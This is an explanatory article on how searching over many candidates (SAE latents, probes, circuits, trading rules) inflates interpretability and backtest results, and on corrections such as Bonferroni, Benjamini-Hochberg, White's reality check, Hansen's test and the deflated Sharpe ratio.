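# Correcting for search effects when interpretability finds features, probes and circuits

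## What is searched, and why the best result looks too good

Mechanistic interpretability studies the internal workings of trained neural networks to explain, predict and control what they do. Much of this work is searching. Suppose a researcher wants to know where a language model represents the sentiment of a sentence. The researcher scores each of the model's thousands of internal units and reports the one with the highest score. Part of that score comes from the model and part from luck, and the share due to luck grows with the number of units examined. The *search effect* is how much a reported result is inflated because it was selected as the best of many candidates. A *candidate* is anything examined in the search, such as a unit, a layer, a circuit or a way of running the analysis.

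The same problem arises in finance. Anyone who tries enough trading rules on one price history will find one that would have made money, so econometricians developed the reality check and the deflated Sharpe ratio to test whether such a rule did better than a search that wide would produce by chance. Interpretability researchers have been trying their own corrections since 2024. Whether any of these corrections can give a valid significance level for a claim about a model's internals depends on what the researcher searched and what they claim to have found.

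### Latents, probes and circuits

Most of the models searched are transformers, networks that process text through a stack of layers. For each token (a word or part of one), a layer holds a long list of numbers called *activations*. Attention heads in the layer carry information from one token to another, and a multi-layer perceptron transforms the information at each token separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a *feature* as a structure in the space of activations, often a direction, whose activation predicts the presence of a concept and which causally influences how the model expresses that concept. Many searches test only whether the activation predicts the concept.

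Single neurons are poor candidates for features, because a neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is an auxiliary network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a weighted sum of a few directions out of thousands. Its encoder turns the activation vector *h* into a much longer vector *z* in which nearly every entry is zero. Its decoder multiplies each non-zero entry by its own direction and adds the results, so that *h* ≈ *Dz*, where the columns of *D* are the directions. In the standard version, training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of *z* that keeps most entries at zero.

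A *latent* is one entry of *z* together with its direction. The feature is the concept that a researcher takes the latent to represent. The latent may not match that concept exactly, but the match can be close. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) mentions a latent whose activity matched the linguistic acceptability of English sentences more accurately than the test set's official labels did.

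Finding such a latent means searching through many others. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, worked with an autoencoder of 32,768 latents at a single layer of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) compares autoencoders with 4,096 to 65,536 latents at one layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B, and Sharkey and colleagues cite one with 16 million latents for GPT-4. Researchers don't have to train their own autoencoders, because Google has published them for its whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters (*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, 2026). The total number of latents somewhat overstates the size of the search, because a latent that never fires can't correlate with anything. In one of the 65,536-latent autoencoders in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, only 22% of the latents, about 14,400,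 ever fired on the evaluation text, while in another design of the same width 90% did.

A *probe* is a simple classifier, usually a linear one, that learns to predict a label from a model's activations. Early probes tested, for instance, whether sentence length could be predicted from a layer's activations. The candidates in a search over probes are places in the model. A large model has dozens of layers, each with a dozen or more attention heads, and the researcher may also choose the token at which to read the activations, so a search can cover a few dozen to thousands of candidates. An autoencoder has many more candidates, but fitting a probe is itself a search over directions, so the probe's accuracy means little unless the researcher measures it on *held-out data*, which is data used neither to fit the probe nor to choose it.

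A *circuit* is a subgraph of a model's components said to carry out a task. The nodes are attention heads, perceptron blocks or latents, and the edges are the routes information takes between them. The standard example is the induction circuit, which has two attention heads. One records at each token which token came before it, and the other finds the previous occurrence of the current token and copies whatever followed. If a text has already mentioned Ada Lovelace, the circuit helps the model continue a second "Ada" with "Lovelace". A graph with *E* edges has 2^*E* subgraphs if each edge can be in or out, so 100 edges allow more than 10^30. That is too many to score, so search algorithms prune the graph step by step, and it is hard to determine how many circuits they have in effect compared.

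Latents, probes and circuits are all descriptions, and researchers check them by intervening. *Ablation* removes a component's contribution, for example by setting a neuron to zero, to see how the output changes. *Steering* adds a direction to the activations. Barez and colleagues give the example of a single direction that can make a model more or less likely to refuse requests, but they point out that the model may also represent refusal elsewhere. Interventions are also subject to the search effect, since a researcher can ablate every head and report the one that mattered most. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) lists selection among many components or circuits as one of four recurring statistical problems in such experiments, along with small samples, stopping early and directing the sampling towards failures.

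### One test and thirty-two thousand tests

A significance test starts from a *null distribution*, the distribution of values a statistic would take if the claimed effect were absent. The statistic might be the correlation between a latent and a sentiment label. The *p-value* is the probability, under the null distribution, of a value at least as extreme as the one observed. Researchers in many fields call a result significant when *p* is below 0.05, and so accept a one-in-twenty chance of a significant result when the effect does not exist.

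If each sentence were labeled by a coin toss, the label would be unrelated to any of the 32,768 latents in Enkhbayar's autoencoder. Testing every latent at 0.05 would still yield an average of 32,768 × 0.05, or about 1,638, false positives, and a threshold of 0.001 would yield about 33. If the latents were independent, the count at 0.05 would stay within about 80 of its average in most runs. But latents are correlated, which doesn't change the average but widens the spread, so the number of false positives may vary greatly from one set of coin tosses to the next.

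One of the two standard measures of error in a search is the *family-wise error rate*, the probability of at least one false discovery among all the tests made. At the usual threshold of 0.05, it passes one half after 14 independent tests. The simplest way to limit it is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the threshold by the number of tests *m*. For 32,768 latents, the threshold becomes 0.05/32,768, or about 0.0000015. The correction works however the tests depend on each other, because the probability that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their probabilities. However, it is stricter than necessary when the candidates are strongly correlated.

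*Holm's correction* gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni's and never yields fewer discoveries. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/*m*, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Every result before that point counts as a discovery. With tens of thousands of latents, Holm's correction seldom yields many more discoveries than Bonferroni's, because after a hundred discoveries the divisor has only dropped from 32,768 to 32,668.

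A researcher who wants a list of promising latents and can accept a few bad entries should control the *false discovery rate* (FDR) rather than the family-wise rate. The FDR is the expected share of false discoveries among those reported, counting an empty list as zero. The *Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* keeps it at or below a chosen level *q*. It too sorts the p-values, then finds the largest rank *k* at which the *k*-th smallest p-value is no greater than *kq*/*m*, and accepts the first *k* candidates. If a hundred latents qualify at *q* = 0.1, the hundredth needs a p-value no greater than about 0.0003, a threshold 200 times looser than Bonferroni's. Because the FDR is an average over hypothetical repetitions of the study, any one list may contain a larger share of errors than *q*. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence. A version that holds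 under any dependence is about eleven times stricter at this number of latents.

The best-known demonstration of what happens without such corrections comes from brain imaging. In 2005, Craig Bennett was helping to develop scanning protocols at Dartmouth College, and the group needed test objects for the scanner. Live Science's *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People* recounts that Bennett scanned a dead Atlantic salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations and asking it to judge their emotions. In 2008, while helping to prepare a talk on false positives, he ran the salmon data through the ordinary analysis for functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in small cubes of tissue called voxels.

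In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) reported that 16 of 8,064 voxels were active at an uncorrected *p* < 0.001, with a cluster of them inside the brain cavity. They then repeated the analysis with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, and again with a family-wise correction that allows for the smoothness of brain images. Neither correction left any active voxels, even at the lax threshold of 0.25. The poster may have helped change practice. According to Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience*, the share of published fMRI studies without a correction fell from 25–40% when the poster appeared to 10% by the time it won an Ig Nobel Prize.

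### Whether there is an effect, and how large it is

A correction of this kind tests whether the winning candidate has any effect at all, but it doesn't adjust the estimate of the effect's size, which is also biased. The estimate for a selected candidate tends to exceed its true value, a bias called the *winner's curse*. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, explain it for commercial experiments in which a firm tries several treatments and adopts the one with the best average. Each average is a true value plus noise, so choosing the highest favours treatments whose noise happened to be positive. They measure the curse as the estimate for the chosen treatment minus that treatment's own true mean. They distinguish this from the gap between the estimate and the true mean of the best treatment available, which the firm may have missed. For a paper about a particular latent, the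 relevant comparison is with that latent's own true value.

The bias is larger when the candidates are closer in true quality. With two equally good candidates and independent normal noise, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.56 standard errors on average. With 32,768 equally good candidates, it is too high by a little over four standard errors, by the same expected-maximum calculation that underlies the deflated Sharpe ratio. If one candidate is much better than the rest, it would have won anyway, so the bias almost disappears. Consistent with this, the simulations by Berman and colleagues found that the uncorrected estimate did best when the treatments differed greatly, while estimates that use separate data for choosing and measuring did best when the treatments were alike.

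The correlation that corresponds to four standard errors depends on the sample size. Enkhbayar used 4,096 sentences, which gives a correlation near zero a standard error of about 0.016, so the best of 32,768 unrelated latents would show a correlation of roughly 0.065. With 100 sentences, the best latent from the same search would show a correlation of about 0.4, which most readers would take for a finding. Both figures assume that the latents are independent and their noise is normal. Latents that rarely fire will deviate from this, especially in the small sample. The search can therefore invalidate the p-value at either sample size, but it greatly inflates the effect size only when the sample is small.

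The classic case of the second kind comes from brain imaging. In *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) noticed that papers in those fields kept reporting correlations above 0.8 between brain activity and personality scores. They estimated the reliabilities of the two measurements at 0.7 and 0.8, so even a perfect underlying relation should show up as a correlation of only about 0.74. They asked the research teams behind 55 papers about their methods and got answers for 53. In 28 of these, the researchers had correlated every voxel with the personality score, kept the voxels that passed a threshold, and used the same data to report the correlation in those voxels.

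This is *circular analysis*, which Vul and colleagues call the nonindependence error. They simulated 1,000 experiments, each with ten subjects and 10,000 voxels of pure noise, and selected the voxels that correlated positively with a score at *p* < 0.01. With ten subjects, a correlation must exceed 0.7 to pass that threshold, so any selected voxel is certain to show a high correlation. Averaging the selected voxels raises it further, because the parts of the noise unrelated to the score cancel out. Vul and colleagues also searched ten trading days of data on 3,315 securities and found stocks whose daily changes correlated at −0.87 with the temperature on an Alaskan island.

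A stricter threshold can help show that an effect exists, but it makes the estimate of the effect's size worse. Vul and colleagues grant that a properly corrected selection can establish that some correlation is there. But only correlations above 0.95 would pass a Bonferroni correction over the 10,000 simulated voxels, so any true correlation that passed would be estimated at 0.95 or more, however weak it was. Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the published correlations were grossly inflated but mainly blamed this combination of small samples and stringent thresholds. The two diagnoses are closely related, because a threshold inflates an estimate only if the researcher takes the estimate from the data that passed it. Vul and colleagues proposed choosing the voxels on one half of the data and measuring the correlation on the other half, which addresses both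 diagnoses. The selection then doesn't bias the estimate, although a small sample will leave it imprecise.

### Too many candidates, the wrong null, the wrong quantity

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that interpretability has deeper problems than the dead salmon result, which needed only a correction for multiple comparisons. We can separate three sources of a false claim. A researcher may have examined *too many candidates*, which is the search effect proper. They may have compared the result with *the wrong null*, a distribution that does not describe what would happen if the claim were false. Or they may have measured *the wrong quantity*, one that can be large even when the claim is false.

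A wrong null may have contributed even to the salmon's 16 voxels. Chance alone should have produced about eight at that threshold, though 16 is not very surprising because smoothing makes false positives cluster. But Bennett and colleagues also note that they did not correct for autocorrelation, the resemblance between successive scans, and ignoring it can make every p-value too small. In interpretability, the usual null is that activations and label are unrelated. Méloux and colleagues show that a probe can predict the sentiment of film reviews better than chance even from a network with random weights, so beating chance is not evidence that the network learned anything about sentiment. Correcting for the number of candidates does not fix a wrong null, because it only tightens the threshold. The p-values still come from the wrong distribution, and with enough data they fall below any threshold.

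A study that measures the wrong quantity usually presents a correlation as a cause. A probe can read information that the model carries over from its input but never uses, and a latent can track a label without affecting the output. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) tests whether intervening on latents that predict a model's errors on multiple-choice questions can correct those errors. Correcting for the number of candidates does not prevent mistaking a correlation for a cause, because the correlation is real and will pass however strict the threshold is.

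Intervening narrows the gap but does not fully close it. Ablation measures a causal effect, but networks often contain several pathways that can each do the same job, so removing a component that does the job may change nothing because another takes over. Méloux and colleagues distinguish the effect of ablating a given head, which is a well-defined number that an experiment can estimate, from the claim that the head is *the* place where the model performs the task. That claim does not follow from the number, even when the researcher tested only one head.

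## The reality check: testing the best of many trading rules

An analyst who tries a thousand forecasting rules on a share index has only one price history to test them on. The analyst can't rerun that history to see whether the best rule would win again, so the significance test has to account for the search. Economists use the term *data snooping* for using the same data more than once to choose or test a model. White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, compares the danger to a newsletter fraud. The fraudster tells half of a large mailing list that the market will rise next week and the other half that it will fall, then repeats the process each week with only the people who received the correct prediction. After several months, a sizeable group has received only correct forecasts, and some of them may pay for more.

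White's *reality check* is a bootstrap test of whether the best of many candidates beats a benchmark by more than luck would explain. A bootstrap recomputes a statistic on many random resamples of the data to estimate how much it varies by chance. Bonferroni's correction would also be valid, but White wanted a p-value that remains informative with thousands of candidates.

### The test step by step

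Let *f*(*k*,*t*) be the score of candidate *k* in period *t* minus the benchmark's score in that period, and let *f̄*(*k*) be the average of this gain over *n* periods. For a forecasting model the score might be the negative squared error, and the benchmark might be a model that always predicts the average return. The null hypothesis is that no candidate truly beats the benchmark, so that even the largest expected gain is zero or less:

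max over *k* of E[*f*(*k*)] ≤ 0.

The test statistic is the largest scaled gain in the sample, *V* = max over *k* of √*n* · *f̄*(*k*). The factor √*n* keeps the size of the noise stable as the sample grows. If some candidate has a real gain, *V* grows without limit with *n*, so the test will detect it given enough data.

In the worst case under the null, *V* behaves like the largest of many correlated normal variables. That distribution generally has no usable formula, so White simulates it. The gains can be arranged in a table with one row for each day and one column for each candidate.

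1. Draw *n* rows at random with replacement, so that some days appear several times and others not at all.
2. Average each column over the drawn rows, which gives every candidate a resampled gain.
3. Subtract from each resampled gain the candidate's original average *f̄*(*k*).
4. Multiply by √*n* and keep only the largest value across the candidates.
5. Repeat 500 or 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of these maxima that exceed the observed *V*.

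The subtraction in the third step imposes the null hypothesis. Without it, a rule that did well in the original data, through merit or luck, would also do well in most resamples. After the subtraction, every candidate has a true gain of exactly zero in the resampled data, so any gain the best one shows there is luck. The null also allows true gains below zero, but luck most easily produces a high maximum when all true gains are zero. A test that limits false positives in that case therefore limits them everywhere under the null.

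White tried the method on daily returns of the S&P 500 index. He took 29 indicators of the kind commodity traders use, such as recent momentum and the gap between two moving averages, and built a linear model from every possible set of three. He compared the resulting 3,654 models over 758 trading days from June 1991 to May 1994. The best model predicted the direction of the market correctly on 54.7% of days, against 50.8% for the benchmark. The same bootstrap applied to the winner alone, as if White had tried nothing else, gives a p-value of 0.0036. Accounting for all 3,654 models raises the p-value to 0.204. A search like this would produce a winner this good about one time in five even if none of the models had any forecasting ability.

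Researchers can also do the calculation one candidate at a time. The p-value usually falls when a new candidate beats the best result so far, and otherwise stays the same or rises slightly. To continue someone else's search, a researcher needs the benchmark, the best result so far, the list of resampled maxima and the random draws that produced them, but not the earlier candidates. Several teams could therefore share one running correction, provided each team entered every candidate it tried.

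### Correlated candidates and clustered days

Each resample draws whole rows of the table, so every candidate is scored on the same days. This preserves the correlation between candidates without anyone having to model it. For example, a 50-day and a 51-day moving average give nearly the same signals, so they do well or badly together in any resample, and the better of the two is hardly better than either one alone. If the analyst resampled each column separately, the two rules would behave as if they were independent, the simulated maximum would be too high, and the test would be too strict.

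Bonferroni's correction does not account for this overlap. In *Stepwise Multiple Testing as Formalized Data Snooping*, Romano and Wolf (2005) consider the extreme case in which all the p-values are identical. The candidates then amount to one test, so the right threshold is 0.05 however many there are. With 3,654 candidates, Bonferroni would still lower the threshold to 0.000014. In White's example, it would multiply the best rule's p-value of 0.0036 by 3,654, giving an adjusted p-value capped at 1, whereas the reality check gives 0.204.

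A rough measure of the difference is the number of independent tests that would have raised the p-value by the same amount. When White scored the same 3,654 models by squared error, correcting for the search raised the winner's p-value from 0.107 to 0.367, about as much as four independent tests would have. White observes that the models' forecasts were highly correlated. The number also depends on how noisy the candidates are, because a few models with very erratic gains can largely determine the maximum.

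Bonferroni is also less practical when the p-values come from resampling. With 500 resamples, the smallest possible non-zero p-value is 0.002. The analyst would need over a hundred thousand resamples to reach a Bonferroni threshold for several thousand candidates. The reality check compares one observed maximum with one simulated distribution, so 500 or 1,000 resamples are enough to test at the usual 0.05 level.

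Drawing single rows is correct only if the days are independent. If good and bad days cluster, the average over 758 days varies more than it would if they were independent. Drawing days singly breaks up the clusters and understates that variation, so the p-value is too small, as it can be in brain imaging when the analysis ignores that successive scans resemble each other. White therefore draws runs of consecutive days, using the *stationary bootstrap* of Politis and Romano. It starts at a random day. At each step it jumps to a new random day with probability *q* and otherwise takes the next day in the calendar. The average run length is therefore 1/*q*, and runs should be longer when the dependence between days is stronger.

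### A century of the Dow

*Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap* (Sullivan, Timmermann and White, 1999) used the reality check to settle a dispute about *technical trading rules*, which turn past prices or volumes into signals to buy or sell. Brock, Lakonishok and LeBaron had reported in 1992 that all 26 rules they tried on the Dow Jones Industrial Average from 1897 to 1986 beat holding cash. They had not searched widely themselves, but investors had been trying out such rules for a century, and textbooks still recommended the ones that had happened to work. A researcher who tests only a few famous rules may therefore get results biased by other people's earlier search.

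Sullivan and colleagues tried to reconstruct that larger search. They assembled 7,846 rules, including 2,049 based on moving averages of the price, 2,040 based on trading volume, and others that buy when the price rises above its recent range. They included only kinds of rule that were in use for a substantial part of the period. Each rule holds the index, bets against it or stays out of the market, and the benchmark always stays out. The table gives the average yearly return of the best rule in each sample, with p-values for that rule alone and for the whole search. Because they used 500 resamples, a reported p-value of zero means below 0.002.

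| Sample | Return of best rule | p-value, rule alone | p-value, whole search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dow, 1897–1986 | 18.7% | below 0.002 | below 0.002 |
| Dow, 1987–1996 | 14.4% | 0.004 | 0.341 |
| S&P 500 futures, 1984–1996 | 9.4% | 0.042 | 0.908 |

The best rule over the first 90 years was a simple five-day moving average, and it did far too well for a search over 7,846 rules to explain its success. In the last decade, the best rule made only six trades and returned 14.4% a year. Its p-value of 0.004 would have been respectable for a rule tested alone, but a search this wide would find something as good by luck about a third of the time. On the futures contract, the correction raised the p-value as much as about 56 independent tests would have, which is far fewer than 7,846 but still enough to make the result insignificant. The average length of the resampled runs made little difference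 there, with lengths of 2, 10 and 100 days giving p-values of 0.909, 0.908 and 0.926.

Sullivan and colleagues also followed the five-day moving-average rule after 1986. Over the next ten years it earned 2.8% a year, with an ordinary p-value of 0.32. That p-value needs no correction for a search, because the rule was chosen before the decade began.

The search effect does not explain the collapse, because the rule had easily passed the reality check. Sullivan and colleagues doubt that the crash of October 1987 was responsible, because leaving out that year did not change the conclusion. They suggest that the rules may once have worked, and that cheaper computing, lower trading costs and more liquid markets have since removed the pattern. If so, the early and late days come from different distributions, and no test on the early days could have guaranteed how the rule would perform on the late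 ones.

The test also measures profit on paper, and investors might not have been able to collect some of the early profit. The five-day rule made 6,310 trades over the century, so a cost of 0.27% per trade would have erased its gains, and Sullivan and colleagues think costs were probably higher than that in the early years. The calculation also assumes that an investor could trade at the closing price that produced the signal. When Sullivan and colleagues delayed every trade by a day, the return of the best rule over the century fell from 17.2% to 7.8%, which was still significant after the correction. But when they chose the winner by its Sharpe ratio, which divides the average return above the risk-free rate by its standard deviation, the delayed version had a corrected p-value of 0.26.

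### Hopeless candidates and Hansen's test

A weakness of the reality check is that adding bad rules to the search makes it harder for a good one to pass. A rule that loses money year after year has no prospect of being the best, but the subtraction in the third step raises its average to zero, the same as every other rule's. Its noise can then raise the simulated maximum, just as a good rule's can.

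Suppose ten independent trading rules have equally noisy gains. The best must be about 2.6 standard errors above the benchmark to be significant at 0.05. If the analyst adds a thousand very poor rules, the threshold rises to about 3.9, and a rule at 3 standard errors is no longer significant, even though none of the added rules could plausibly have beaten it. Someone who wanted to discredit a good rule could therefore do so by adding poor ones to the search.

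Noisy candidates cause a related problem, because White's statistic compares raw gains. Suppose a steady rule's yearly gain has a standard error of 1 percentage point and a volatile rule's has a standard error of 10. The volatile rule will show a gain above 16 points by luck about one time in twenty, so the threshold for the better of the two is about 16 points. If the steady rule gains 5 points a year, its gain is five standard errors above zero but far below that threshold.

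Peter Hansen's *A Test for Superior Predictive Ability* (2005) fixes both faults. Hansen handles unequal noise by *studentizing* the gains, which means dividing each candidate's average by its own standard error before taking the maximum. The steady rule then scores 5 against a threshold of about 2. He handles hopeless candidates by changing the recentring. A candidate whose average is more than √(2 ln ln *n*) standard errors below the benchmark keeps its negative average in the resamples, so it almost never supplies the maximum. He moves all the other averages to zero, as before.

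With White's 758 days the cut-off is about 1.95 standard errors. It rises with the sample size, slowly enough that any candidate truly worse than the benchmark will eventually fall below it, but fast enough that a candidate exactly as good as the benchmark eventually won't. In a sample of 758 days, about one in forty of the candidates that merely equal the benchmark would still fall below the cut-off by chance. Hansen's test is therefore more powerful than White's when the search includes many poor candidates, but its error rate depends a little more on having a large sample.

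### Which candidates pass

Both tests return one p-value, for the best candidate. But a fund manager choosing among hundreds of strategies, or a researcher with a list of promising latents, wants to know which ones pass. Romano and Wolf point out that White proved a limit on the probability of a false discovery only for the case where no candidate beats the benchmark. Statisticians call this *weak control* of the family-wise error rate. It doesn't justify accepting every candidate above the reality check's threshold, because a list of winners requires *strong control*, which limits that probability whichever candidates beat the benchmark.

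Romano and Wolf's *stepdown* procedure provides strong control and usually finds more winners than the shortcut. It first accepts every candidate whose gain exceeds the 95% point of the simulated maximum over all candidates. It then removes those candidates, recomputes the 95% point of the maximum over the rest, and accepts any that exceed the new, lower threshold. It repeats this until a round adds nothing. Every round uses the same resamples, so the extra computation is slight.

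Repeated testing at 0.05 does not raise the error rate above 0.05. When the procedure makes its first false discovery, it has so far removed only candidates that really do beat the benchmark, so all the useless candidates (those that don't beat it) are still in the pool. The threshold in that round covers the whole pool, so it is at least as high as the threshold for the useless candidates alone. A useless candidate can therefore pass only if the best score among them exceeds the 95% point of its own distribution, which happens at most 5% of the time. The bootstrap estimates these thresholds, so the guarantee is exact only in the limit of a large sample.

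The procedure improves on the reality check as Holm's correction improves on Bonferroni's, except that it uses the actual correlation between candidates. How far the threshold falls depends on which candidates the first round removes. If 100 of 10,000 independent and equally noisy candidates pass, the threshold for the rest falls by less than a hundredth of a standard error. It can fall much further if the gains are not studentized and the first round removes the noisiest candidates. In the example of the two rules, if the volatile rule gains 20 points and passes, the threshold for the steady rule drops from about 16 points to under 2, so its gain of 5 points is now enough to pass.

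Romano and Wolf nonetheless recommend studentizing whenever a reliable standard error is available, and they prefer to recompute it in every resample, whereas Hansen reuses the original. Their procedure still recentres every candidate fully, so very poor ones make the test stricter than necessary. They prove that its error rate converges to exactly 5% only if at least one candidate equals the benchmark and none is worse.

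### What the tests assume

All three methods need a complete table of gains, with a column for every candidate that could have been reported. If the table includes only candidates that survived an earlier search, the p-value will be too small. Sullivan and colleagues argue that omitted rules matter only if their returns are largely unrelated to those of the included rules, since near-copies hardly change the maximum. To check that their collection was broad, they counted the independent patterns of variation that contributed more than a negligible amount to the returns. The 26 rules of the 1992 study had 11 such patterns. When they added rules drawn at random from the full collection to make a set of 500, the count rose to 196.

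The set of rules must also be fixed in advance. An analyst who designs new rules based on the first results has in effect also searched the rules that other results would have suggested. A reality check that includes only the rules actually tried will then understate the search.

White's proofs assume a fixed number of candidates and a growing number of observations. He argues informally that the number of candidates may also grow, so long as the collection does not become too complex, but a search over tens of thousands of candidates with a few hundred observations is far from the case he proved. The approximation is also weaker when gains contain extreme values. In simulations that White cites, the bootstrap thresholds were much closer to the true ones when there were few outliers. The bootstrap is least reliable for candidates whose whole score comes from a handful of observations, such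 as a trading rule with six trades or a latent that rarely fires.

The resampled units must be interchangeable, or they must come from a series whose behaviour does not change over time and in which only nearby units depend on each other. An analyst can draw independent observations one at a time and daily returns in runs of consecutive days. With text, the analyst should draw whole documents, because sentences from the same document resemble each other.

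When candidates have fitted parameters, White resamples the gains without refitting the models, which saves a lot of computation. This is valid if the models were fitted on far more data than the test uses, or in some special cases such as least-squares models scored by squared error. *The White Reality Check and Some of Its Recent Extensions* (Corradi and Swanson, 2011) reviews bootstrap methods for cases where the error in the fitted parameters does not become negligible.

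In finance, the largest obstacle is often missing data, because people keep the winning rule and discard the returns of the others. In place of those returns, the deflated Sharpe ratio can use an estimate of how many independent trials were run and how widely their results varied.

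## The deflated Sharpe ratio and the probability of backtest overfitting

In *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, Bailey and López de Prado (2014) proposed estimating the Sharpe ratio that the best of many worthless strategies would reach by luck, and comparing the selected strategy's ratio with that estimate rather than with zero.

A *backtest* simulates how a trading strategy would have performed on past prices. It is usually scored by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation. Analysts multiply the ratio by the square root of the number of periods in a year to put strategies on a common scale. A strategy that earns 0.04% a day above the risk-free rate, with a standard deviation of 1%, has a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.04 and an annual one of 0.04 × √252, or about 0.63. In *How hard is it to pick the right model?*, Aparicio and López de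 Prado put the ratio of the S&P 500 at 0.38 for 1996–2014 and note that even the best hedge funds typically average below 2.

Sharpe ratios from short histories are very noisy. If a strategy's true ratio is zero, the annual ratio estimated from *y* years of data has a standard error of about 1/√*y*, whether the returns are daily or monthly. In a one-year backtest, about one in six such strategies will therefore have an estimated ratio above 1.

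### The best of N worthless strategies

Suppose an analyst tries *N* independent strategies whose true Sharpe ratios are all zero. Each strategy's score, its estimated Sharpe ratio measured in standard errors, is then a draw from the standard normal distribution. Let *Z*(*p*) be the value that such a draw falls below with probability *p*. The expected value of the highest score follows in four steps.

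1. Take the level *a* = *Z*(1 − 1/*N*). Each strategy exceeds it with probability 1/*N*, so on average one of them does. The best strategy stays below *a* with probability (1 − 1/*N*)^*N*, which is close to 1/*e*, or 37%.
2. Take a higher level, *b* = *Z*(1 − 1/(*Ne*)), which each strategy is *e* times less likely to exceed. The best strategy stays below *b* about 69% of the time.
3. This far out, each equal step upwards divides the tail of the normal curve by roughly the same factor. Another step of length *b* − *a* therefore divides it by about *e* again, and the probability that the best strategy stays below *a* + *x*(*b* − *a*) is close to exp(−*e*^(−*x*)). This is the *Gumbel distribution*, which describes the maximum of many draws.
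4. The mean of *x* under that distribution is the Euler-Mascheroni constant, *g* ≈ 0.577, so the expected maximum is about *a* + *g*(*b* − *a*).

Rearranging gives the usual form:

E[max] ≈ (1 − *g*) *Z*(1 − 1/*N*) + *g* *Z*(1 − 1/(*Ne*)).

With 1,000 strategies, *a* is 3.09 and *b* is 3.38, so the best should score about 3.26 standard errors. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) proves the approximation for large *N* and gives √(2 ln *N*) as an upper bound. Even with ten strategies, the approximation gives 1.57, close to the exact value of 1.54.

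| Independent strategies | Expected best score (standard errors) | Upper bound | Expected best annual Sharpe ratio, five-year backtest | Years of data needed to bring that ratio down to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 0.94 | 4.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.46 | 10.6 |
| 32,768 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 1.85 | 17.2 |

The expected maximum grows slowly with the number of trials. Testing 32,768 strategies instead of 32 only doubles it, so the first few dozen trials account for about half the inflation. Bailey and colleagues calculate that with five years of data, 45 independent trials are enough to raise the expected best Sharpe ratio to 1. Halving the inflation takes a backtest four times as long.

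### Deflating the winner

The deflated Sharpe ratio uses the expected maximum as its benchmark. All the ratios in the formula are per period, not annual. If *V* is the variance of the estimated Sharpe ratios across the trials, the benchmark is

SR₀ = √*V* · [(1 − *g*) *Z*(1 − 1/*N*) + *g* *Z*(1 − 1/(*Ne*))].

The winner's ratio SR then gives

DSR = Φ( (SR − SR₀) · √(*T* − 1) / √(1 − *s*·SR + ((*k* − 1)/4)·SR²) ),

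where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, *T* is the number of returns, *s* is their skewness and *k* is their kurtosis. Skewness is negative when large losses are more common than equally large gains, and kurtosis is higher when extreme returns are more common. A normal distribution has a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of 3.

The terms in *T*, *s* and *k* make up the standard error of the Sharpe ratio. A fund that effectively sells insurance collects small premiums and occasionally suffers a large loss. A short record may contain fewer such losses than the fund should expect, so its Sharpe ratio is less reliable than one from normally distributed returns. *The Sharp Razor* (López de Prado, 2017) gives the example of a fund with two years of monthly returns, an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.59, a skewness of −2.4 and a kurtosis of 10.2. Against a benchmark of zero, the formula gives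 0.913, whereas normally distributed returns with the same Sharpe ratio would give 0.982. A third year of similar returns would raise the fund's figure to 0.953.

The blog post *Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018) gives an example in which an analyst reports a strategy with an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.5 over 1,250 trading days, with a skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 10. The analyst chose it from 100 independent trials whose annual Sharpe ratios had a variance of 0.5. The expected maximum for 100 trials is 2.53 standard deviations. Multiplying by √0.5 gives an annual benchmark of 1.79, and the deflated Sharpe ratio is 0.90, below the usual threshold of 0.95. The table shows how the result depends on the inputs.

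| Inputs | Deflated Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|
| As reported | 0.90 |
| Normal returns | 0.94 |
| 46 trials instead of 100 | 0.95 |
| Variance across trials of 0.2 instead of 0.5 | 0.99 |
| Benchmark of zero, as if there had been no search | 0.999997 |

The variance across trials matters more here than the exact number of trials. Sampling noise alone would produce a variance of about 0.2 over five years, so the reported 0.5 suggests that the strategies really differed in quality or that their returns were far from normal. The formula treats the whole spread as luck, so a search that mixes good and bad strategies sets a higher benchmark for its winner than a search among equally worthless ones.

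The 0.90 is the probability of observing a Sharpe ratio lower than the reported one if the strategy's true ratio equals the benchmark. The blog post misinterprets it as a 90% chance that the strategy has a positive Sharpe ratio. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, lists this confusion among five common errors in using the measure. The chance that a strategy is real also depends on how many of the tested strategies are real. Suppose 100 of 1,000 strategies are real, and a test at the 0.05 level detects 59% of the real ones. The test will pass 59 real strategies and 45 of the 900 worthless ones, so 43% of those that pass will be worthless.

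### How many trials there effectively were

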